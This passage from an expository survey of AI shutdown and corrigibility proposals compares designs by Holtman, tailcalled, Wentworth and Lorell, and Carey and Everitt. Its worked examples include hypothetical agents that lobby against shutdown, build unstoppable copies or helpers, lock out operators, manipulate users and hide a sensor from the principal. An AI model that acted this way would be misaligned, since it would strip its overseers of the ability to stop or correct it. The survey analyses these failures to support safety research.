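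### Delicate variables and the person on the path

Path-specific objectives make a similar cut for parts of the world unrelated to buttons. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since there may be no defensible ranking of them and designers may not trust themselves to write one. In other cases, the law forbids the obvious reward, as with deliberately moving a market price, or the agent could tamper with the mechanism that delivers the reward.

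To score an action *a*, the designer chooses a default action *ā* and works out what the delicate variable Z would have been under that default. The score is the expected reward of *a* with Z held at those values, while everything else responds to *a* as usual:

E[U_{a, Z_ā}].

This leaves no path from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The designer can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z tends to drift on its own, or freezing Z at its present value. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. These effects combine what happens under two different actions, so real-world experiments cannot generally measure them beyond a single time step, and designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

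Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short way.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so that position stays fixed at "on the path" in every plan. Barging therefore doesn't clear the short way, and the long way scores highest. To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also compute a corrected reward, hidden from both agents, that subtracts 11 for barging.

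| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. It then sees that the person is in the river, fixes the person's position there instead, and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, and the agent does better on the corrected reward than one that would go the long way regardless. But it also has no reason to pull the person out.

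A designer could directly forbid barging in this tiny world. The other experiment, a simulated content recommender, is closer to the cases the method is meant for. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the system shows them, and they return more often if they get good recommendations. The training process repeatedly replaces the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best, which favours systems that make users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since winning loyalty through good service seemed acceptable.

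Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. None of them stopped the drift entirely. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

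### Where to make the cut

In both methods, the designer decides which part of the world to cut out of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of delicate variables a complicated ethical decision. It is also a technical problem, because the designer must divide the world into variables, draw the arrows between them and observe things such as beliefs.

A cut can be too narrow to protect the terminal that carries the signal. Holtman's terminal agent is indifferent to the signal I, but the terminal's metal and circuits belong to X, which still affects the reward. The agent may therefore take the terminal apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying parts and scrap nearby that are easier to get. These precautions are taken in the real world, and they work only if L represents them accurately.

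A cut can also remove too many causal paths. If a designer marks all the principal's beliefs as delicate, the agent has no more reason to tell her about faults than a causally indifferent agent does.

The designer may not even be able to find the right variable in a learned model. Holtman requires only that certain sensor readings in the planning world match the real ones for every combination of state and action, not that the whole model be intelligible. But the record contains only the combinations that have occurred. Suppose that in earlier runs somebody pressed the stop button, and the agent did nothing after each press. The record is then consistent both with a button that disables the motors and with one that merely makes the agent choose to do nothing. If L learns that the button disables the motors, the agent again has a reason to avoid a press in the planning world. Holtman accepts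 that observations alone cannot rule out models that misrepresent the agent's actions, and relies on random exploration and a preference for simpler models to exclude them in most cases.

Neither method makes harmful side effects less likely in general, and the recommender's remaining drift is one such side effect. Holtman does, however, propose a guard against damage to the computer that runs the interlock. The designer caps the reward so that no plan can earn more than some total B, and subtracts 200B whenever sensors detect an intrusion near the computer. Even a plan with a 99% chance of evading the sensors has an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than it could earn. This works only against damage that L can predict.

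The interlock agent would also neglect its stop channel. If the wire from the button corrodes, repairing it takes time and adds nothing to the planned reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) had already proposed a way to make such neglect less dangerous. An operations centre keeps sending the agent cryptographically signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent treats their absence as a press of the button, so a broken line stops it.

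### The dispute over Holtman's correction terms

That earlier paper edits the agent's reward instead of its planning world. Before the press the agent receives the task reward, and afterwards the shutdown reward. At the moment of the press it also receives a one-off correction,

f = V_N − V_S,

where V_N is what an agent that pursued the task reward for ever would earn from that moment on, and V_S is what an agent pursuing the shutdown reward would earn. The agent goes on to earn V_S, so its total from the press onwards is V_N. Before the press, it therefore acts exactly as if it would pursue the task reward for ever.

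Utility indifference uses a similar compensation, but calculates it by conditioning on whether the principal asks for shutdown. Holtman later wrote that Soares and colleagues had failed because they used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. In a simulation that shows the difference, an agent can stake one step's production on a gamble that either doubles it or reduces it to nothing, and a mechanical arm presses the button if the agent loses. With the older compensation, the agent gambles even when its chance of winning is 30%, because losing triggers a button press and the compensation excludes those cases. With Holtman's correction, the agent declines any gamble with less than a 50% chance of winning.

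The main simulation is a car factory that runs for 25 steps. A petrol car earns 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The press is due after the sixth step, but the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for delay without the correction, but with it never lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compared.

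The corrected agent can still fail to protect equipment it will need after the button is pressed. In one run, it could have given up one car to prevent a breakdown that would later halt electric production. It didn't, and it made nothing once the breakdown came. To fix this, Holtman added a second term, g, which subtracts 10,000 at every step in which an agent that switched to the shutdown reward would expect to earn less than 5. With g, the agent gave up the car and prevented the breakdown. Holtman has since explained that g protects this equipment, not the button itself.

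Holtman concluded that an agent with both terms meets all five demands set by Soares and colleagues, including the one about created agents, if some conditions on the agent and its surroundings hold. John Wentworth disputed this in the discussion of his own *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024). He argued that an agent that plans as if it will pursue the task reward forever has no reason to make its helpers stoppable, and will prefer helpers that ignore the button. He suspected a mistake in Holtman's proof. A defender pointed to the simulation, in which an agent with only the first term was indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable second assembly line, and an agent with both terms built the stoppable one.

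Wentworth then proposed a test in which the agent must build one of two machines and makes no choices afterwards. One machine always makes a petrol car in every step, while the other switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. Wentworth is right that an agent with only the first term prefers the unstoppable machine. With Holtman's discount of 0.9 per step, that machine is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 to the agent. If somebody presses the button after six steps, the stoppable machine is worth about 14.7, because the correction counts its electric cars at 1 each and does not make up for the lost petrol cars.

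The simulation produced a different result because its stoppable line waits for a signal from the main agent, whereas Wentworth's machine responds to the button directly. An agent that pursued the task reward forever would never send the signal, so it would value both lines equally.

Adding g reverses the choice in Wentworth's test, though he was less confident about this case. The unstoppable machine now incurs the penalty in every step, for a discounted total of 100,000. The stoppable machine incurs it in only five steps, for about 41,000. But pressing the button one step earlier would reduce that total by about 6,600, so an agent that could influence the timing would now have a reason to get the button pressed sooner. Holtman's claim that g creates no incentive to lobby holds for the simulated assembly line, but not for a machine that responds to the button itself.

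The proof that the defenders cite shows only that the agent will preserve the shutdown reward inside its own program. It does not cover separate machines with controllers of their own. The agent preserves the reward because the correction subtracts what an *intact* agent would earn after the button press. Suppose an intact agent would earn 10 by making electric cars, and an altered one would earn −20 by continuing with petrol. Altering itself would lower the agent's reward by 30, and nothing would make up the loss. The proof therefore depends on the correction, which Wentworth had guessed it overlooked.

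It also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains. Holtman found that without this assumption, the agent would build a device to sabotage electric production whenever it detected only the shutdown reward in the agent's program. The device would never go off in reality, but it would lower the calculated V_S and so raise the correction. A revised correction removes this incentive by calculating V_S as if the agent's program looked the same as before.

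Neither term gives the agent a reason to make certain kinds of helper stoppable. The shutdown reward counts only finished cars, so a helper that makes only petrol engines does not reduce the agent's reward after a press. Holtman expected most agents to prefer helpers that they could stop and redirect, since their own plans might change. This is plausible, but Holtman has not proved it, and an agent might still build a helper that it could redirect but that would ignore the principal. In 2021 Holtman described the general problem of stopping every created agent in an emergency as still unsolved.

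## Fixing the button or fixing the wish to press it

One problem with Taylor's die was that people who found that the button didn't work might stop the agent by other means, so the agent had a reason to manipulate them beforehand. A designer can avoid this by intervening one step earlier, on whether anyone wants to press the button.

An agent that plans with an intervention that fixes a variable has a reason to maintain whatever lies between that variable and its own shutdown, but no such reason to maintain what comes before it. Two proposals on LessWrong, a forum whose topics include AI safety, fix different variables.

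### A utility function over wishes

*Stop button* (2021), by a forum member who writes as tailcalled, intervenes on the wish. Let B be 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down within, say, a minute, and 0 otherwise. Let V be whatever utility function the designers originally wrote for the task. The agent maximises the expected value of

U = B_s + V_f,

where the subscript s marks the value under an intervention that makes a human try to press the button, and f the value under an intervention that makes everyone leave it alone. The formula has the same shape as causal indifference. But when the intervention keeps the button up by removing the wish, nobody pushes it in vain, so nobody goes looking for explosives.

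Suppose the task is worth 10 and a human who tries to press the button always succeeds. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that something else, such as a falling box, hits the button and stops the agent before it has done any work.

| Plan | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button accessible | 1 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Wall it off | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Press it at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall it off, watch people closely, and press it when one of them wants to | 1 | 10 | 11 |
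| Launch a copy that has no button, then press its own | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the first three rows, the agent behaves as tailcalled wanted, neither blocking the button nor pressing it. It also has no reason to frighten people into pressing the button or charm them out of it, because neither would change what people want under the two interventions. However, if the task is worth 100, walling off the button scores 100 and leaving it accessible scores 99, so B needs a large weight relative to the task's value, just as the penalty k does in causal indifference.

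The fourth plan illustrates a flaw that tailcalled pointed out and thought tolerable. Because a person might trip on the way to the button, an agent that maximises U will build an elaborate system for detecting when someone wants to press it. The fifth plan illustrates a worse flaw. In one of the post's own scenarios, the AI stops when people press the button, but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both terms of U are still high. Nate Soares, *Corrigibility*'s lead author, replied that the agent would have an incentive to make a copy that carries on like this, since it could then press its own button and still get the task done. In the table, the copy gains 0.2 by escaping the falling box. Tailcalled considered this a separate problem, to be handled by a penalty on the agent's overall impact.

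The agent also has a reason to keep people alive, because a dead person cannot try to press the button. That is welcome, though tailcalled worried that the agent might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. But the possibility of being shut down gives the agent no reason to please them, so if people matter to the task, V has to include them.

Finally, a designer must decide whose wish counts. Taken literally, "no human tries to press" means that every human must consent before the agent may work. A wish also counts if a third party has corrupted it. In another of the post's scenarios, aliens alter people's brains so that they want to press the button, and the agent presses it for them.

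### When the agent itself caused the wish

Soares's main objection concerned cases where the agent itself makes people want to press the button. He imagined an agent whose task leads it to set up equipment for killing everyone. When people see the equipment and run for the button, the agent locks the doors. Its utility function seems to deal only with wishes to press that come from an outside intervention, and these people want to press because of what the agent has just done.

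This objection to the formula fails. If people already want to press the button, an intervention that makes them want to press it changes nothing, so B_s equals B, and locking the doors reduces both to 0. The reply from tailcalled made this point and described how the agent would learn. The designers would train it in a model of the world with two linked parts, one for physics and one for people's actions. They would run the agent's current policy in this model, including anything it does that alarms people, and at some point swap in people who want to press the button. An agent that had built itself a fortress would then fail to stop, and training would correct it.

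Soares then asked whether training would produce an agent that maximises U. In the training model, people's wishes never respond to the agent. An agent that understood the rest of the world well would find this very odd and might suspect that a hidden force was acting on human brains. It could test this by behaving frighteningly and watching whether people ran for the button. If they didn't, it would know that it was in a run that rewarded V. Once it was working in the real world, it would find that the force had gone, and it might also lose whatever it had learned about respecting people's wishes.

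At first, tailcalled answered that the agent would not learn to frighten people because nothing in training would reward it. Soares replied that humans invented condoms, although evolution never rewarded the invention, because evolution had given them general abilities that they could apply to new ends. He agreed that an agent would see no benefit in deceiving people about its purposes if it were certain that its behaviour could not affect their desire to stop it. But he doubted that this kind of training would produce that certainty, and he noted that anyone could win money from such an agent by betting that people would want it stopped as soon as it acted frighteningly.

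For a simple stop button, tailcalled still thought the danger was small, because the agent shuts down soon after people turn against it and so sees little evidence that they are reacting to it. In December 2021, tailcalled conceded that the objection is strong for any richer kind of control.

In the example, an AI orders food for a meeting. It learns in training that what people say about food comes from a fixed inner preference, and that it earns reward by satisfying that preference. After deployment, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. Once could be a coincidence, but after several objections the better explanation is that people are reacting to the suggestions. Their objections then no longer look like evidence of the fixed preference, so the AI has no reason to heed them. Training cannot easily prevent this. If an objection follows a suggestion by chance one time in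 ten, five in a row happen one time in 100,000, so an AI that stops listening after five loses almost no reward in training.

A later repair by tailcalled applies both interventions within realistic situations. Let S be the condition that people do in fact want to press, and F that they don't. The agent then maximises

(E[B_s | S] + E[V_f | S]) + (E[B_s | F] + E[V_f | F]).

This keeps training closer to the real world, but conditioning on what people want makes the situations on which the agent is scored depend on its policy again. Suppose its policy is to seize the button in public and start mass-producing paperclips. To evaluate this policy under F, the agent must imagine a world in which people watch it happen and don't want to stop it. The best explanation tailcalled could think of for this was something like a black hole swallowing the Earth. The agent would avoid the policy because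 V is low in such a world, which tailcalled did not regard as sane reasoning.

### Two component agents, each with a veto

The second proposal, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, intervenes on the button. Wentworth had explained in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* why an ordinary maximiser cannot behave as its designers want. Suppose the agent can reach a poor result A1 or a good result A2 while the button stays up, and a result B once somebody has pressed it. The designers want it to spend resources to get from A1 to A2, but none to move between B and either of them. The agent can't rate B as equal to both A1 and A2, because it would then have to rate A1 and A2 as equal. It must therefore have no ranking at all between B and the other two, which is impossible for a maximiser of a single utility function.

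Even an agent with such a gap in its preferences may tamper with the button. Suppose that, left alone, the world reaches A1 with probability 0.4, A2 with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5. The agent commits to causing a press in half of the A1 cases, and to preventing a press in two-fifths of the B cases so that the world reaches A2 instead. The probabilities become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A press is as likely as before, and the only net change is a shift from A1 to A2, which the agent prefers. But it has overridden the principal in 40% of cases. Wentworth suspected that causality was somehow the key to preventing this.

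Wentworth and Lorell put two component agents inside one AI. One has a utility function for the task, u₁, and the other has a utility function for shutting down, u₂. The task agent maximises

E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]

and the shutdown agent maximises

E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

The AI acts twice, and between the two steps it becomes clear whether anyone has pressed the button. At each step, its two component agents must agree on what the AI does. If either refuses, the AI takes a default action the designers chose. The agents can bargain and make binding contracts.

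Their first contract is a bet on whether the button will be pressed. The task agent plans as if the button were certain to stay up, so by its own reckoning it loses nothing by promising to follow the shutdown agent's preferences after a press. The shutdown agent plans as if a press were certain, so it promises to follow the task agent's preferences if the button stays up. Each gains full control in the case it treats as certain by giving up its influence in the case it treats as impossible. Whichever agent was right then controls the second step, so the AI works if the button is up and shuts down if it is down.

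The veto covers what the AI builds in the first step. Tom Everitt remarked in the discussion that the design is closely related to causal indifference. But under causal indifference, a large enough task reward could outweigh the penalty for launching a helper that ignored one stop request in ten. In this design, the shutdown agent compares the launch with the default action, finds a 10% chance of a failed shutdown, and refuses, whatever the size of the task reward. It would accept a helper that always stops, provided that the helper's own creations stop too, since anything still running after a press lowers u₂. Responsiveness therefore passes from each created agent to the next. The shutdown agent compares expected values, though, so a contract that gave it something else it valued after a press could make up for a slightly unreliable helper.

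Wentworth and Lorell also argue that the AI will leave the button alone, because neither component agent has a model in which anything influences the button. They were least confident of this claim, since bets with outsiders who used an ordinary model might still give the AI a motive to influence it.

One critic in the discussion thought he could show that both component agents would agree to a manipulation. His example has three equally likely cases. In the first, somebody presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both agents get 0 in both cases. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the task agent and −6 to the shutdown agent. If the AI would press the button in the third case, the task agent expects 0 given no press, and the shutdown agent expects (0 − 6)/2 = −3 given a press. If the AI would leave the button unpressed, the task agent expects (0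 + 6)/2 = 3 given no press, and the shutdown agent expects 0 given a press. Both agents expect more when the AI leaves the button unpressed, so both would vote for that.

Wentworth replied that this calculation conditions on the button, whereas his component agents intervene on it. Under an intervention, the third case stays in both averages whatever the AI plans to do with the button, so the plan improves neither average. The critic accepted this. The example shows that a veto alone is not enough, because with ordinary conditioning two parties with opposed interests can both gain from the same manipulation.

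### On either side of the button

The AI's reading of the button is downstream of the cut, and both component agents want it to be accurate. If the sensor is wrong 5% of the time, each agent expects to lose control of the AI that often, even though it is certain that the button is in the state that favours it. Both would therefore support using resources to improve the sensor.

The people who might press the button are causally upstream of the intervention that sets its state. Wentworth confirmed to a reader that the shutdown agent would not veto removing the button, since it expects a press in any case. The hope is that the task agent, which expects no press, won't bother to remove it. This protection is weak, because if the metal in the button's casing were worth 0.01 to the task, the task agent would propose taking it, and the shutdown agent would not object as long as the AI could still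 read a state called "pressed" or "unpressed".

The critic with the three cases took this further, arguing that both component agents have a large stake in the button, and people can cut its wires or block the camera that watches it. Both agents would therefore like it to be in a sealed vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans inside. Wentworth and Lorell accept the general point in their post. The AI doesn't try to keep the button working or the operators alive, and it would not particularly care if its work happened to kill them.

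The agent in *Stop button* would preserve both the people and their route to the button, because these come after the wish to press it in the causal chain. Its weakness is that it could make an unstoppable copy of itself, a problem the veto deals with. A designer could try combining the two approaches, with one component agent planning as if nobody wanted to press the button and the other as if somebody did. The difficulty would be that a wish is much harder to identify in the AI's model of the world than the state of a button.

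The problem gets worse if the intervention is made downstream of the button. Another reader pointed out that both component agents would agree to copy themselves to other machines, since each expects to end up in charge. If the intervention were on the signal that reports the button's state, they would leave the receiver out of the copies, because each would expect the right signal to arrive anyway. Wentworth replied that copying is harmless as long as the copies respect the signal, and that both component agents want the signal to be accurate. His reply holds only if the intervention is on the button itself.

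### More than one chance to press

The two-step design allows for only one press. One reader worried that the component agents might build a machine that checks the button once, finds it unpressed, and pursues u₁ forever, so that a later press would have no effect.

For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell propose one component agent for each moment at which the first press might come, and one more for the case in which it never comes. The component agent for time T plans with

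do(button unpressed before T, pressed at T).

A button with 100 possible pressing times needs 101 component agents, each with a veto. The arguments about betting and created agents still apply. The same method could in principle cover other instructions, with a component agent for every sequence of instructions the principal might send.

The number of vetoes then becomes a problem. Ten yes-or-no instructions allow 1,024 sequences, each with its own component agent. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of refusing a given action, all 1,024 would agree about once in 30,000 times. Even the 101 agents for a single button would all agree only 36% of the time. One participant raised this as a reason to doubt that the approach extends beyond shutdown. Another answered that agents for neighbouring pressing times want nearly the same things, so their refusals would not be independent. The first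 found that plausible for a button, but not for unrelated requests such as building a power plant or baking a cake. The second was unsure whether the AI would still have no motive to manipulate people if the button could be pressed at any instant.

### What a veto can block

Even two vetoes can prevent useful work. One objection involves an investment that yields slightly less than the default action at first and much more later. Suppose the default action yields 1 in each of two steps, while investing yields 0 and then 10. A component agent that is certain of a stop after the first step compares 1 with 0 and vetoes the investment. If the true chance of a stop is 1%, the default is worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 on average and investing is worth 9.9, so the veto reduces the principal's expected value by about four-fifths.

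Wentworth replied that this depends on the shutdown utility function, u₂. The numbers in the example measure success at the task, which u₂ need not count. If u₂ depends only on whether everything has stopped, the early loss doesn't matter to the shutdown agent, so it has no reason to refuse. This answers the example as stated, but many investments leave something running, such as a half-built factory, and the shutdown agent would still have to agree to those.

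A u₂ of this kind makes the default action harder to choose. The designers want a default that does little harm, most obviously doing nothing, but an AI that does nothing may already be as good as shut down. The shutdown agent could then veto every proposal and lose nothing, so it needs an option that it prefers to the default. One suggestion was an extra action, "do nothing and give the shutdown agent one point". The two agents could then agree on a lottery in which the AI works with probability 0.9 and takes the extra action with probability 0.1. Both would do better than under the default, but the principal would lose a tenth of the AI's work.

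The component agents might threaten each other instead of agreeing peacefully. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to give the task agent most of the bargaining power, so that people could see what the AI does when it mostly pursues the task. A critic asked how one agent could have more bargaining power when both have a full veto. Either could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything until it got one. The threat would be worth making if it expected the other to give in. The critic considered making vetoes work only some of the time, but he thought this would weaken the design without ending the threats. He also considered giving the component agents built-in beliefs that make threats look unwise, but he thought this would be fiddly and would also give them false beliefs about other systems.

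Another reader noted that each component agent would have a reason to destroy the other before the button's state was known, and that the balance might fail if one became much cleverer than the other. The proposal sets these concerns aside by assuming that both agents stay within the negotiation.

If the component agents reach an efficient bargain, the AI as a whole maximises a weighted sum of the two expectations. This is the causal-indifference formula again, limited by the vetoes, with a weight set by negotiation rather than by the designer. Wentworth observed that the probability the AI appears to assign to a button press would then mostly reflect how much power each agent had, rather than the evidence.

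### Planning against the evidence

Several participants objected to this disregard for evidence. After a press, the task agent can see that the button is down but must still plan as if it were up. In the two-step version this does little harm, because the task agent has already given up its influence in that case. But one critic doubted that designers could keep component agents mistaken in this way, or keep the mistake from spreading to their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback. He added that the intervention is partly a feature of how the component agents plan rather than a belief about the world, but said he did not yet understand the full answer.

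Elliott Thornley, in *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, raised the same worry about a later design by Jeremy Gillen, in which an AI's plan must pass a validation step that the AI is not supposed to influence. Gillen answered that his agent has only true beliefs. It knows it could rig the validation but doesn't want to, because it needs the result to know what to do next, just as a patient doesn't rig a medical test. This defence doesn't apply to Wentworth and Lorell's component agents, because each plans as if it already knew the result.

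Taylor pointed out that the whole AI would also take the same kind of bad bets as an agent built around the die. Wentworth did not think this was necessarily fatal, since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. He would first try adding a third component agent that uses the unaltered model of the world, doesn't care what the AI does, and only tries to make money by betting against the other two. Its bets would pull the AI's probabilities back towards the truth. Wentworth had no argument about whether this agent would also bring back a motive to influence the button. It might, because a trader that bets on a press gains if the press happens, and this trader could use its model to work out how to cause one.

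## Shutdown instructability: obey, keep the human able to ask, be safe to stop

The proposals so far change how an agent plans, in the hope that acceptable behaviour will follow. Shutdown instructability describes the behaviour itself, as a combination of obedience, vigilance and caution, so it applies to any agent regardless of its design. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy with all three properties does not harm the principal on average.

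### A chatbot trained to keep people talking

Their running example is a highly competent future chatbot, trained to maximise the time that a user spends with it. Some users value the conversation and others don't. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the user is less likely to end it, and if she does ask it to stop, it can open a new window and carry on. The model has six variables:

- L is what the user wants. It is 1 if she values the conversation and 0 if she doesn't, each with probability 1/2.
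- M is the chatbot's early choice, the D1 of the general model. It is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her and 0 if it doesn't.
- H = M ⊕ L is her request, with 0 for "shut down" as before. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so H is 1 when exactly one of M and L is 1.
- O is the chatbot's response to the request, the D2 of the general model.
- S = O, so the chatbot stops if and only if it chooses to.
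- U = S(2L − 1) is her utility. A conversation she values is worth 1, one she doesn't value is worth −1, and a stopped chatbot is worth 0.

If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, H equals L, and she asks for a stop exactly when she doesn't value the conversation. Manipulation reverses this, so she asks for a stop exactly when she does value it.

Carey and Everitt compare two policies. Under *respect-obey*, the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user and does what she asks (M = 0, O = H). It therefore runs exactly when she values the conversation, and her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/2. Under *manipulate-invert*, the chatbot manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she would otherwise ask, then does the opposite of what she asks (M = 1, O = 1 − H). The two reversals cancel out, so it still runs exactly when she values the conversation, and her expected utility is the same.

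The outcomes are the same, but only respect-obey is shutdown instructable. If a user wanted the other chatbot off for a reason of her own and told it so, it would keep talking.

### Obedience

As defined earlier, a policy is obedient if

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.

This rules out ignoring the request, and it also rules out obeying in person while a helper carries on.

The intervention extends the condition to requests the principal would never make. Suppose every user values the conversation, so L is always 1, and the chatbot never manipulates anyone and always runs. Nobody asks it to stop, so P(S=0 | H=0) is undefined. Under do(H=0), however, the chatbot keeps running, so it is disobedient.

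Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, obedience on distribution:

P(S≠0, H=0) = 0.

This chatbot meets the weaker condition because it never receives a request and then refuses it. A policy that meets this condition, ensures vigilance and is cautious is *weakly* shutdown instructable. Such a policy could still refuse if a user changed her mind and sent a request, or if somebody else sent one.

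### Vigilance

Obedience doesn't help if the principal gives the wrong instruction. A chatbot that manipulates its user and then obeys her runs only when she doesn't value the conversation, so her expected utility is −1/2.

Write *pa* for the values of all the variables that directly affect the principal's decision, which are the parents of H in the diagram. She is vigilant if

E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa] implies H = 0.

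A policy ensures vigilance if, with probability one, the human asks the agent to stop whenever, given her information, stopping it is better than what will otherwise happen.

"Information" is meant broadly here, because *pa* includes influences that the human may not notice. In the chatbot example, *pa* consists of M and L. When the chatbot manipulates a user who doesn't value the conversation and then obeys her, the formula treats the manipulation as part of her information. Given M = 1 and L = 0, continuing the conversation is worth −1, but she doesn't ask the chatbot to stop, so she isn't vigilant.

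Both expectations use the agent's actual policy, including what it will do after her decision, so they are correct given her information, though she may believe something different. If an agent reports that all is well whatever happens, its report is worthless as evidence, and a principal who trusts it may fail to be vigilant. If the agent is about to stop anyway, she has no need to ask. Manipulate-invert therefore ensures vigilance and fails only on obedience, since it is going to stop whenever its user doesn't value the conversation, and a request would gain her nothing.

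A vigilant principal may request shutdown more often than she needs to. If she always requests it, she is vigilant no matter how little she knows. Carey and Everitt note that knowing more about the agent's plans lets her stay vigilant with fewer requests.

### Caution

An agent could meet both conditions and still do harm by making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot takes over a user's bookkeeping and deletes her copies of the accounts. Her utility is then −3 if it keeps running, because it pesters her, and −5 if it stops, because she loses her accounts. She is therefore right not to ask it to stop. Both conditions hold, because she is vigilant and the chatbot would obey if she asked, but her utility is still −3.

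Caution closes this loophole by requiring that

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where 0 is the neutral level. The bookkeeping chatbot fails, because stopping it is worth −5.

The condition requires only that shutdown cause no loss on average across all situations. This is weaker than Carey and Everitt's description of a cautious agent as one that can always be shut down without loss. If stopping is worth 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth, the average is 0, so the agent meets the condition even though stopping it in the tenth case causes a loss.

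The choice of neutral level matters too. In the earlier example of a machine that is sometimes faulty, stopping the agent was worth −0.2 on average, because somebody still had to repair the fault. An agent would fail the test even if it had no influence over faults. Carey and Everitt observe that a designer can shift any utility function so that 0 stands for whatever level they require. Setting the neutral level at −0.2 would let this agent pass, but would also lower the guarantee by 0.2.

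One can check all three conditions for every policy available to the original chatbot. It may manipulate or not, and it may then obey the instruction, invert it, always run or always stop. Every policy is cautious, because stopping is always worth 0.

| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Respect, invert | No | Yes | −1/2 |
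| Respect, always run | No | Yes | 0 |
| Respect, always stop | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, invert | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, always run | No | No | 0 |
| Manipulate, always stop | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Three of the eight policies are shutdown instructable, and two of those never hold a conversation. Dropping either obedience or vigilance allows a policy that leaves the user worse off by 1/2 on average.

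### Why an instructable policy does no harm on average

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the principal's expected utility is at least 0, and they prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Let A be the set of situations *pa* that can occur and in which, given the principal's information, what will happen has lower expected utility than stopping the agent, that is, E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa].

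1. *Vigilance.* In every situation in A, the principal asks for a stop.
2. *Obedience.* The agent is certain to stop under do(H=0). Setting the request doesn't change anything that came before it, so the agent must be certain to stop in each situation that can occur, not just on average. It responds in the same way when the principal makes the request herself. The agent therefore stops in every situation in A.
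3. When the agent stops, U and U_{S=0} are the same, so E[U | pa] = E[U_{S=0} | pa] throughout A. Outside A, E[U | pa] is at least as large as E[U_{S=0} | pa], by the definition of A.
4. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
5. *Caution.* E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, and so E[U] ≥ 0.

The third step shows that A is empty. A situation belongs to A only if stopping is strictly better than what will happen, but the agent stops in every situation in A, so the two are equally good. Obedience and vigilance together therefore ensure that, given the principal's information, stopping the agent is never strictly better than what it will actually do.

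The proof uses caution only in the last step. Without caution, the principal still does at least as well as if the agent had stopped. Non-obstruction extends this comparison to principals whose values change. Weak obedience would also be enough for the proof, because the second step requires only that the agent stop when the principal actually requests it.

The converse of the theorem is false, since manipulate-invert is beneficial but not instructable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* goes further, proving that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An agent can defer to its principal, leave the shutdown switch alone and still have negative expected value for her, for instance if she never uses the switch.

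That paper's own design gives an agent five rewards in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. The paper uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that such an agent is beneficial, but the agent itself meets only the theorem's obedience condition. For the vigilance condition, the paper assumes that the human is vigilant. For the caution condition, it assumes a setting where an immediate shutdown is worth at least 0 on average.

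The paper also covers an agent that falls slightly short. Suppose the agent acts without approval, lies or breaks one of the other safety rules with probability p, the worst outcome is −B, and its work is worth g on average when it breaks none of them. The principal still benefits on average if (1 − p)g − pB is at least 0, so p can be at most g/(g + B). If g = 1, the agent may fail about 9% of the time when B = 10, but only about once in 10,000 times when B = 10,000.

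The multi-round version is much less useful because its bound is informative only if even the worst round has an expected value of at least B, the maximum value any round can have.

### An agent that hides a sensor

The theorem compares the principal's position with a neutral level, not with what she could have had if she had known more. Suppose letting an agent continue is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, and stopping it is worth 0. A sensor shows which case holds. The agent obeys every request and decides whether the principal sees the sensor.

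If she sees the sensor, she asks for a stop in the bad case only, and her expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the agent hides it, she can judge only by the expected utility of always letting the agent continue, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. Since this is more than the 0 she gets from stopping, she can let the agent continue every time and still count as vigilant. The agent is also obedient and cautious, so it is shutdown instructable, even though hiding the sensor lowers her expected utility by 0.2.

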